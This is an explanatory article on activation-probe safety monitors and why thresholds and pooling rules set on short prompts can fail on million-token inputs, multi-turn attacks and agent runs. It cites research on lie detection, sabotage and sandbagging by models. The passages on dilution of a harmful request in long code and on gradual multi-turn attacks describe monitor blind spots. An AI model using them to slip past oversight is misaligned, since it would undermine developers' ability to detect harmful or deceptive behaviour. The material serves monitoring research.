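# Do internal safety monitors calibrated on simple prompts fail on long, complex tasks?

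## What an internal monitor is and how one is calibrated

An internal monitor checks a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble a pattern associated with something unwanted, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a lie or an act of sabotage. Developers often build these monitors from short, simple examples and use similar examples to calibrate them, which means setting the alarm level. They then want to run the monitors on prompts as long as several books, and on agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps with little supervision.

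Some internal monitors calibrated on simple prompts fail badly on long, complex tasks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a standard monitor trained on short prompts missed almost every attack in very long ones, though better ways of combining the scores of single tokens fixed much of the problem. Other monitors still work on long tasks. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), monitors trained on largely artificial conversations detected sabotage in long agent runs. Researchers understand some other failures less well, such as when an internal pattern changes its meaning during a conversation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

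### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the tokens available to it at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, attached documents, tool results and whatever the model has written so far. The longest contexts are now about a million tokens.

Each token passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token, called an activation. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 80,000 activations in Llama-3.3-70B.

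A token's activation depends on the token and on everything before it in the context. The word "bank" has a different activation after a paragraph about rivers than after one about loans. Monitors rely on this dependence, because the activation at the full stop of a sentence can carry information about what the whole sentence claimed. It also causes problems, because a long context can change the activations of words that a monitor handled well in a short one.

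Most monitors use only one layer or a few. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes for true and false statements and found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) settled on layer 31 of Llama's 80 layers after testing the choice on held-out data.

### Building a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and the linear probe is the simplest kind. Its developer collects examples that have the property of interest and examples that lack it, runs all of them through the model, and stores an activation *x* for each. Training then produces a vector *w*, which is a direction in the space of activations, and a single number *b*. The score of any new activation is

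*score = w · x + b*

where *w · x* means that each number in *w* multiplies the matching number in *x*, and the products add up. A high score places the activation on the side of the examples that have the property.

The examples can be very simple. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used true and false statements built on templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In 2024, researchers at Anthropic needed even less material for their probes on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Here the fault was a hidden trigger that made the model behave harmfully. The researchers trained the probes on a generic question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly.

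There are two common ways to find *w*. One is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means about 88%. It then adjusts *w* and *b* step by step to lower a penalty on wrong probabilities, which is heaviest for confident mistakes.

The other method, difference of means, needs no step-by-step fitting. The developer averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other: *w = μ⁺ − μ⁻*. One natural choice for *b* puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does for medical questions. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with lies averaging (4, 1) and honest answers averaging (2, 3). Then *w* is (2, −2). The halfway point is (3, 2), which scores 0 if *b* is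 −2. A new activation of (5, 2) scores 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 and counts as a lie. An activation of (2, 2) scores −2 and counts as honest.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that this can happen when the training statements also vary in a second property whose direction in the activations is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression then tilts *w* to cancel the interference from that property. The tilt helps on data like the training data, but it may not fit data where the second property varies differently. This is one reason to worry about any probe whose training examples are all of one type. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means gave directions with more influence on the model's output.

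That influence is the basis of steering. A steering vector *v* is a direction that a developer adds to the activations to change what the model does:

*a′ = a + βv*

Here *a* is the original activation, *a′* replaces it while the model writes, and *β* sets the strength. A positive *β* pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a single vector for both measuring and steering. The vector's product with the activations measures how strongly a trait is present, and adding a multiple of the vector at layer 20 changes how the model plays games about sharing money or cooperating. However, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells in which linear directions for personality traits were effective probes but weaker steering vectors.

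### Scores, thresholds and errors

A linear probe gives one score per token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole prompt or action. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one, for example by taking their mean or maximum. The monitor raises an alarm if the pooled score exceeds a threshold.

Two rates measure a monitor's errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that raise none. The table shows nine prompts with invented scores and two possible thresholds.

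| Prompt | Truth | Score | Alarm at threshold 2.0 | Alarm at threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 4.1 | yes | yes |
| B | harmless | 3.4 | yes | no |
| C | harmful | 3.0 | yes | no |
| D | harmful | 2.6 | yes | no |
| E | harmless | 1.2 | no | no |
| F | harmful | 0.9 | no | no |
| G | harmless | 0.4 | no | no |
| H | harmless | −0.5 | no | no |
| I | harmless | −1.3 | no | no |

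At a threshold of 2.0, the monitor flags one of five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of four harmful prompts, a miss rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 removes the false alarm on prompt B but increases the miss rate to 75%.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't require choosing a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80.

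A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should flag. McKenzie and colleagues' probes are meant to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which a lot could go wrong for someone. Their preferred design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of low-stakes inputs, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. AUROC mostly reflects how a monitor ranks ordinary cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless inputs that score highest.

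Calibration sets the monitor's threshold. The developer chooses a set of examples, decides how many errors are tolerable, and adjusts the threshold until the monitor stays within that limit on those examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for some of their text classifiers corresponding to a 0.1% refusal rate on conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with a language model.

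The chosen set has to be large enough. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless cases and wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it. The threshold is too low only if all *m* cases score below the top 5%, which has probability 0.95^*m*. This falls below 5% at *m* = 59, the minimum that Gao gives. The cases must also be independent, so ten excerpts from one conversation do not count as ten cases.

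More data cannot fix distribution shift, which is a difference between the prompts chosen to calibrate the monitor and the cases it handles in use. A developer who checks only the AUROC can miss such a shift, because the AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. If longer prompts raised every score in the table by 2, the AUROC would stay at 0.80, but at the old threshold of 2.0 the false positive rate would jump from 20% to 60%. If every score fell by 2 instead, the AUROC would still be 0.80 and there would be no false alarms, but the monitor would miss three of the four harmful prompts.

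### Why developers want probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they take little extra compute. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, and adds little more than one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions or written reasoning. This second model has to process the whole transcript again.

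According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They estimate that a simple probe adds around 0.1%, though this figure is illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. The estimate rises to 3% if the developer appends a question to the prompt and takes the activation at the end of it, because the model has extra tokens to process. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes reduce the cost by a factor of about a million compared with language models of similar accuracy.

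These savings have already influenced the design of working systems. Anthropic reports that its first set of classifiers increased compute by 23.7%, while the next generation, which runs a linear probe before checks that need more compute, adds about 1%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of language-model reviewers.

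A second argument for probes is that activations may hold information that the text lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, where one denial is true and the other is a lie. Once the written reasoning is removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell them apart, but the probe could, with an AUROC of 0.995.

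In more ordinary cases, access to the model's original activations may give a monitor only a small advantage. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's result, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from a replay through the same model with the wording, formatting or system prompt altered. Monitors using the original activations were consistently better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best replay. For everyday monitoring, saving compute is therefore a stronger reason to choose a probe than access to the original activations.

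### Three ways a task stops being simple

"Long and complex" covers several changes that put strain on different parts of a monitor.

A user may paste half a million tokens of harmless code and add one plainly harmful request at the end. The request is as easy to recognise as it would be in a short prompt, but it makes up a tiny fraction of the input. The added length mainly affects the pooling rule. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observed that probes which average over all tokens do worse on long inputs, because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones.

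Harder content can make a probe fail even when the text is short. For example, adding "not" to a statement about a city lengthens it by only one word. But in one of the models that Marks and Tegmark examined, the direction that separated true from false plain statements at a middle layer was nearly at right angles to the one that separated true from false negated statements. A probe trained on plain statements would therefore be of little use on negated ones, and no pooling rule could correct this because the error would be in *w*.

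A step is one action of an agent together with its result, and an episode is one whole run. An agent that renames thirty files one at a time takes thirty steps, even if the transcript is short and each step is trivial. A monitor can raise a false alarm at any step, so a modest false positive rate per step can be much higher per episode. The meaning of an action also depends on what came before, so deleting a backup may be routine at one point and sabotage at another. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues for this reason that a threshold on one internal feature is not enough for agents, and combines such features with the state of the environment, the position in the episode and the previous action.

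A monitor can therefore work under one of these changes and fail under another. Taking the maximum token score instead of the mean may fix a probe's errors on long documents but not on negated statements. Training on more varied statements may improve *w* but leave the threshold wrong for an agent that takes two hundred actions.

Real tasks tend to involve all three changes at once, and so do many experiments, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a monitor to fail. In an update on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, UK AISI reported that both its probes and its text monitors got worse when it moved to a larger model and a hacking exercise that required software tools. This surprised the team. The model, the difficulty of the material and the form of the task all changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

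## How token scores are combined over a long input

A pooling rule reduces all of a prompt's token scores to one number. A short prompt has a few hundred scores and the longest prompts have nearly a million, but the same threshold usually applies to both. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well different rules handle this difference in length. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained most of them on short prompts only, and then ran them on prompts of about 900,000 tokens.

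### The main pooling rules

Let *sⱼ* be the score of token *j*, *n* the number of tokens and *S* the pooled score. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

*S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n*

Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens deserve more weight. The probe has two vectors. A value vector *v* gives each token its score, *sⱼ = v · yⱼ*, and a query vector *q* gives it a second number, *aⱼ = q · yⱼ*, called its attention logit. The pooled score is then

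*S = [exp(a₁)·s₁ + … + exp(aₙ)·sₙ] / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)]*

This is still an average, because the weights add up to 1. In the Gemini probes, *yⱼ* is the activation after a small two-layer neural network has transformed it. Each probe usually has ten heads, each a pair of vectors, and adds up their results. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a simpler softmax probe, which uses each token's score, divided by a constant, as its attention logit. Tokens with higher scores therefore get more weight.

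An exponential moving average runs through the input in order and gives recent tokens the most weight:

*Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁*, starting from *E₀ = 0*

The pooled score is the highest value of *E*. With *α* = 0.5, the setting in the Gemini experiment, a token's influence halves with each token that follows. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule to help probes handle long inputs. The developer trains the probe with mean pooling and switches to the moving average only when the monitor is in use.

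MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, takes the highest score that each head gives to any token and adds these maxima together:

*S = maxⱼ(v₁ · yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v₁₀ · yⱼ)*

The maximum of rolling means slides a window along the input, averages the scores inside it, and keeps the highest average. For a window of ten tokens,

*S = maxᵢ[(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊₉) / 10]*

McKenzie and colleagues used this rule with 40-token windows. The probe the Gemini team eventually selected uses ten-token windows and replaces the plain average inside each window with an attention-weighted average.

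### A short request in a long document

Suppose a monitor averages token scores and raises an alarm when the mean is above 0. A harmful request takes up 200 consecutive tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (200 × 5 − 800) / 1,000 = +0.2, which is just high enough to raise an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is (1,000 − 899,800) / 900,000, or about −1.0, and the monitor raises no alarm. The request's tokens still score +5, but the longer prompt contains far more tokens that lower the mean.

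Attention pooling delays this effect. Suppose the request's tokens have attention logits 5 higher than the rest, so each gets exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of a harmless token. In the short prompt, the request then gets 97% of the total weight. In the long one, the same tokens share the weight with 899,800 others and get 3%. To keep 97%, their logits would have to be about 12 higher than the rest. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, but training on short prompts doesn't push a probe to learn a gap of 12 when 5 is enough.

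The other rules respond to a local peak, so the amount of text elsewhere doesn't lower the score. The table gives the pooled scores for the example, with a single head for the hard maximum. Its last column shows the result for a harmless prompt with one stray token that scores +5 (and, for attention pooling, has the same high logit).

| Pooling rule | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | Harmless 1,000 tokens with one stray token |
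|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | +4.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Moving average, then maximum | +5.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| Hard maximum | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | +5.0 | +5.0 | −0.4 |

The main danger of a hard maximum is that one harmless token with a stray high score can trigger a false alarm, and a longer input offers more chances for such a token to appear. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. For 900,000 tokens, the chance is 1 − 0.999999^900,000, or 59%. Keeping it at 1% would require a rate of about one token in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true chance could be well below 59%. However, a developer who calibrates on 8,000 short prompts of 500 tokens has only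 4 million tokens, too few to measure a rate that low.

Averaging scores over a small window reduces the risk from stray tokens but dilutes any harmful passage shorter than the window. Cunningham and colleagues average over windows of 16 tokens when training Anthropic's probes, so that one token with a spuriously high score can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

### Whether a new threshold would be enough

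A diluted score can still be useful. If every harmless token scored −1, the long prompt with the request would average −0.9987 and a harmless one exactly −1, so a threshold between the two would separate them. In practice, if the averages of harmless documents differ by more than about 0.001, the small increase caused by the request can't be reliably distinguished from that variation.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), setting a new threshold was enough to keep a mean-score detector working on padded prompts. Harmless padding pulled the mean score of harmful prompts towards the padding's own average, but that average was still well above the scores of the ordinary harmless prompts used for calibration. A pool that weights each token by its own score, like the softmax probe, also kept working. This pool is much less sensitive to padding, but enough padding can still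 dilute the request. In the worked example, where the scores differ by 6, the request would get only about 8% of the weight in a 900,000-token input.

Learning a new threshold did not fix mean pooling in an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*. They cut long documents to 2,048 tokens, inserted a passage with personal data into half of them, and trained probes on activations from the open model Qwen3.5-9B to tell the two kinds apart. The training and test documents had the same length, so the probe could learn a threshold suited to that length. With mean pooling it reached only 72% accuracy, compared with 100% for MultiMax. The comparison is imperfect because the mean-pooled probe used the model's last layer and MultiMax a middle one, and there were only 100 test documents. Even so, the result suggests that averaging can lose information about a short passage,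 and that this can happen at only a few thousand tokens.

### How the Gemini team built and calibrated its probes

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes almost entirely on short prompts. They list 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each, and security experts wrote or selected them and labelled them. The team also used harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened, but did not list their number separately.

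The team built long harmless prompts from real coding requests with personal information removed. They had Gemini name public code repositories related to each request, kept those with permissive licences, and added the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the model's limit. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of such a collection of code, at the end, or just before the last repository. They did not use any of these long prompts to train the main probes or set their thresholds.

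This design isolates the effect of length well because the harmful request stays short and intact and the added text is harmless code, much as in the worked example. This also makes the attack fairly easy to detect for a long input. The experiment doesn't test harmful content that is scattered through the code, or that a reader can recognise only by putting distant passages together.

The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data. A miss rate had a weight of 5, a false positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and a false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so the quantity to minimise was in effect

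*(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55*

with both rates measured per prompt. One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore cost as much as ten points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic, where even a small false positive rate affects many innocent users.

The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This selection usually reduced the weighted test error by less than one percentage point. The choice of architecture, meaning the pooling rule and the small network before it, mattered more. A typical version of the best architecture had a weighted test error about 4 percentage points lower than a typical plain mean-pooled probe.

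### What happened on long prompts

The table shows the share of attacks that each probe missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% |
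| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% |
| Selected (maximum of rolling means with attention) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |

The mean-pooled probe detected about 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of long ones. Attention pooling was better on short attacks but still missed seven out of eight long ones. The three probes that respond to local peaks detected nearly all the long attacks, and the selected probe did so with few false alarms.

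Comparing the two linear probes comes closest to isolating the effect of the pooling rule, because both start from a probe trained with the mean. Replacing the mean with the moving average, and choosing a new threshold on short prompts, reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% but raised the false positive rate on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. A similar change to the attention probe had an even larger effect. When it was trained normally but then used with the hard maximum, it missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

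The way the probe was trained may explain these false alarms. Training with an average allows a few high scores in a harmless prompt, as long as the low ones outweigh them. If the maximum is then used instead, those few high scores can trigger a false alarm. Training with the maximum from the start reduced the false positive rate to 7.76%, and averaging within short windows reduced it to 1.23%. Using more heads seemed to raise the rate. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, although results for this design varied so much between training runs that the exact figure is unreliable.

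In Kramár and colleagues' evaluation, the attention probe raised no false alarms on the 812 long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. When they repeated the evaluation with a lower weight on missed attacks, the probe missed 92.21%, again with no false alarms. Dilution explains this pattern, and their description of the method mentions it as a second reason for using MultiMax. These results contradict the first reason they give, that the attention probe's weighting suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", meaning too many false alarms.

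The absence of false alarms also means a lower threshold for long prompts might have helped the attention probe. The team did not report an AUROC for long prompts, so it is unclear whether the probe still ranked long attacks above long harmless prompts.

The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but the miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts all fit a smaller set of 231. For example, 203 out of 231 is 87.88%. The team removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which probably explains the smaller number. With 231 cases, the difference between 87.88% and 3.03% is beyond doubt, but the difference between 3.03% and 1.73% is only three attacks.

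The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate on long attacks depends on the threshold as much as on the pooling rule. With the lower weight on missed attacks, the miss rate rose to 9.96%, while the false positive rate on long harmless prompts fell from 1.23% to 0.37%. Mean pooling missed every long attack. Pooling by local peaks kept a large advantage over averaging at both settings.

An automated search arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, to try about 2,500 probe architectures, starting from an attention probe. The best one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence that a probe can carry over from short to long prompts, because the search used feedback from some long prompts. In statistical comparisons, this probe and the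 selected one were both clearly better than the older designs but indistinguishable from each other.

### Training on long prompts instead

A developer can also keep attention pooling and train the probe on long prompts. In the Gemini experiment, this reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false positive rate of 1.17% on long harmless prompts. Attention pooling could therefore handle a million tokens. In the worked example, training on long prompts would have favored the larger gap between the attention logits of harmful and harmless tokens.

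Training on long prompts is difficult because they produce so much data. If one activation consists of 5,000 two-byte numbers, a single prompt of 900,000 tokens produces 9 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. The Gemini team could not fit the whole training set in its processors' memory and had to build special software to move data in and out. Training that included long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts only.

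Using 22 times the resources to train one final probe may be acceptable, because probes take few resources to train compared with language models. It is a serious burden for a team that trains every design 100 times or searches through thousands of designs. Better pooling achieved almost the same result without the extra training resources. The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. The two probes' long-attack figures may not be strictly comparable, because 1.34% doesn't correspond to a whole number of attacks in a test set of 231 and may come from a different selection.

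An attention probe can run with the same amount of computation per token however long the input becomes. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only its current average and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives, the average moves towards that token's score by a fraction equal to the token's share of the total weight. An ordinary new token's share shrinks as the total grows, so the formula also shows the dilution.

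### Attacks that build up over a conversation

Even with better pooling, the probes handled multi-turn attacks poorly. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34%. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, so it barely distinguished them from attacks.

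There are at least two possible reasons the monitor does poorly on multi-turn attacks. One is that the training data contained just 41 of them, about 1% of the total, and the team did not test whether more would help. The other is that these attacks may have no short passage that gives them away. Each message may look like something a security student would ask, and only the direction of the conversation is suspicious. A rule that uses only the ten highest-scoring tokens doesn't add up weak evidence from across the conversation.

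A peak in the token scores can still reflect a relation between distant parts of a text, because each token's activation depends on all the text before it. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user's message contradicts the developer's instructions, which no single phrase can reveal. On three Qwen models, MultiMax was right in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 78% to 82% for a probe that used only the last token. Some tokens' activations evidently carried information about both messages. For multi-turn attacks, more and better training conversations may therefore matter as much as the pooling rule.

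Kramár and colleagues also found that none of their techniques does much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor. Their findings nevertheless shaped the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The researchers recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model.

### Why averaging did better on shorter texts

McKenzie and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained six kinds of probe on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on conversations, medical notes and other texts from outside sources. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best. The hard maximum and the maximum of rolling means did worse overall, but almost as well on one set of doctor-patient conversations.

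The researchers' explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole text. In one test prompt, someone had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit and wondered whether that was wrong. The attention probe rated the prompt as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A hard maximum is even more prone to this kind of error, because nothing else in the prompt can offset one alarming word. In another prompt, the word "jammer" scored high, but the attention probe gave more weight to words about research purposes and rated the prompt as low-stakes.

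Length accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. McKenzie and colleagues' training examples averaged about 100 tokens. Their test texts averaged between 23 and 804 tokens, depending on the data set, and none had more than 4,000. Texts in the longest test set were therefore about eight times as long, on average, as the training examples, whereas the long Gemini prompts were at least 90 times as long as the longest of the short attacks. Averaging token scores can still detect a signal in a text eight times as long if the signal is spread over much of the text, but it is unlikely to when only 200 of 900,000 tokens are relevant.

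The Gemini results support this reading. Attention pooling missed 9.98% of short attacks, compared with 15.31% for MultiMax, and both had a false positive rate of 0.3% on ordinary short prompts. MultiMax did raise fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues also used an open model from Google to test their designs on public classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic or judging whether an action is ethical. The test examples in these tasks resembled the training examples, and attention pooling had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above 0.979 for the same probe using a maximum instead.

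McKenzie and colleagues had already observed dilution on a much smaller scale. When they asked for a travel plan for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, the harmless first half lowered the probe's score. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues list high-stakes content in a harmless context as one source of error for the probe.

The two teams also looked for different things. The Gemini team looked for requests for working cyberattacks. Such a request usually appears in one place, and harmless code around it doesn't make it acceptable. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, and whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on details throughout the text. They ranked the pooling rules by AUROC, which stays the same when all scores shift equally. The Gemini team applied a fixed threshold, so such a shift can cause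 many errors.

Another reason may be how the activations are processed before pooling. McKenzie and colleagues took the maximum of simple linear scores, whereas the Gemini probes first pass each activation through a small network. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling before and after a network for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Maximum pooling did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when applied directly to the activations, but better in all twelve when a network processed each token first. For questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the network raised the AUROC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937 and left the mean at 0.91. The parallel with McKenzie and colleagues is loose, because they took the maximum of one score per token, whereas pooling activations directly takes the maximum of each number in the vector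 separately and can mix values from many tokens.

In other work on short texts, averages also do well, but the choice of pooling rule matters little. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three open models, using 17 properties such as academic tone and toxicity. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. Rules that average over many tokens ranked highest, but the best had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token alone. The choice of method for finding the direction made a difference of 0.15, about ten times as much. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), maximum pooling did worse than the last token in every case. That test put maximum pooling at a disadvantage because the direction was fitted only to last tokens but applied to all the others.

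A developer who compares pooling rules on short examples will therefore often find that averaging works best or that the rules perform nearly equally. Both results are correct for those examples, but they are almost no evidence of how the rules will perform on a prompt a thousand times as long.

### Rules between the average and the maximum

Some recent probes are designed to detect a short harmful passage without letting a single token determine the result. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in Anthropic's earlier probes. Because those probes focus on the highest-scoring tokens, technical terms from biology or chemistry can trigger them in harmless expert discussions. Adding many such discussions to the training data had not eliminated these false alarms.

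One probe averages the scores in each window of 16 tokens and, during training, averages the eight highest windows instead of keeping only the top one. For harmless conversations, the training also penalises large differences in score between the suspicious windows, which discourages isolated spikes. At a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, the share of harmful conversations it caught was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than for strong earlier probes that also work while the model is writing. Neighbouring windows overlap, so all eight can come from the same short passage, and a brief request can still raise the score.

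The method helped less on the data of McKenzie et al. On a version of the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates, it scored slightly higher than the earlier Anthropic design but up to 1.4 percentage points below the best alternative. He et al. suggest two reasons. The high-stakes texts averaged only about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related conversations, so they had less room for sustained evidence. "High-stakes" is also a looser category than the forbidden weapons content, which experts had defined precisely.

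None of this shows how the method would perform on a million tokens. The eight highest-scoring windows out of 900,000 are still extreme cases, and harmless code of that length may well contain eight windows that look dangerous.

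## What happens to an alarm threshold as tasks get longer

A threshold set on short prompts can fail on long tasks even with a suitable pooling rule. A change of context can shift all the scores without affecting the AUROC, and false alarms add up over an agent's steps.

### Scores that move while their order stays the same

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested how well a probe's rankings and threshold carry over to new domains. In each of 20 domains, it fitted a probe for compliance, set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and applied both to every other domain. Ranking barely worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.952 in the original domain to 0.943 elsewhere. The median false positive rate rose only to 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

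Prompts from real users can cause similar errors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used 200 instructions from a curated collection to set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate per prompt. A linear probe then raised false alarms on 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain this, because another detector had a lower false positive rate when the team calibrated it on the same number of real prompts instead of curated ones.

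Length alone may matter less than content. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold so that 10% of tokens in a general text collection exceeded it. In 600-token contexts, 11.3% did. The rate varied more between types of text, from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. However, 600 tokens is far shorter than an agent's transcript.

A badly placed threshold can also make a probe look worthless when its scores still contain information. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hide something. One probe, with a threshold set on answers to ordinary instructions, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. The same probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold,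 was 0.75, which is mediocre but clearly better than chance.

### A threshold error in a well-known result

That probe follows a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code.

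The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of harmless responses' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all harmless responses and used the value that 1% of the token scores exceeded. With the correct threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Detection fell after the correction, so the old threshold, which was based on tokens, must have been too low. This is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages do, which should make a threshold based on tokens too high. Differences in response length may explain the result. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 500 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short responses contribute only 10 of 49,010 tokens, so the threshold based on tokens stays near 0. At that threshold, both short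 responses raise false alarms, so the false alarm rate is 2% of responses, twice the intended rate.

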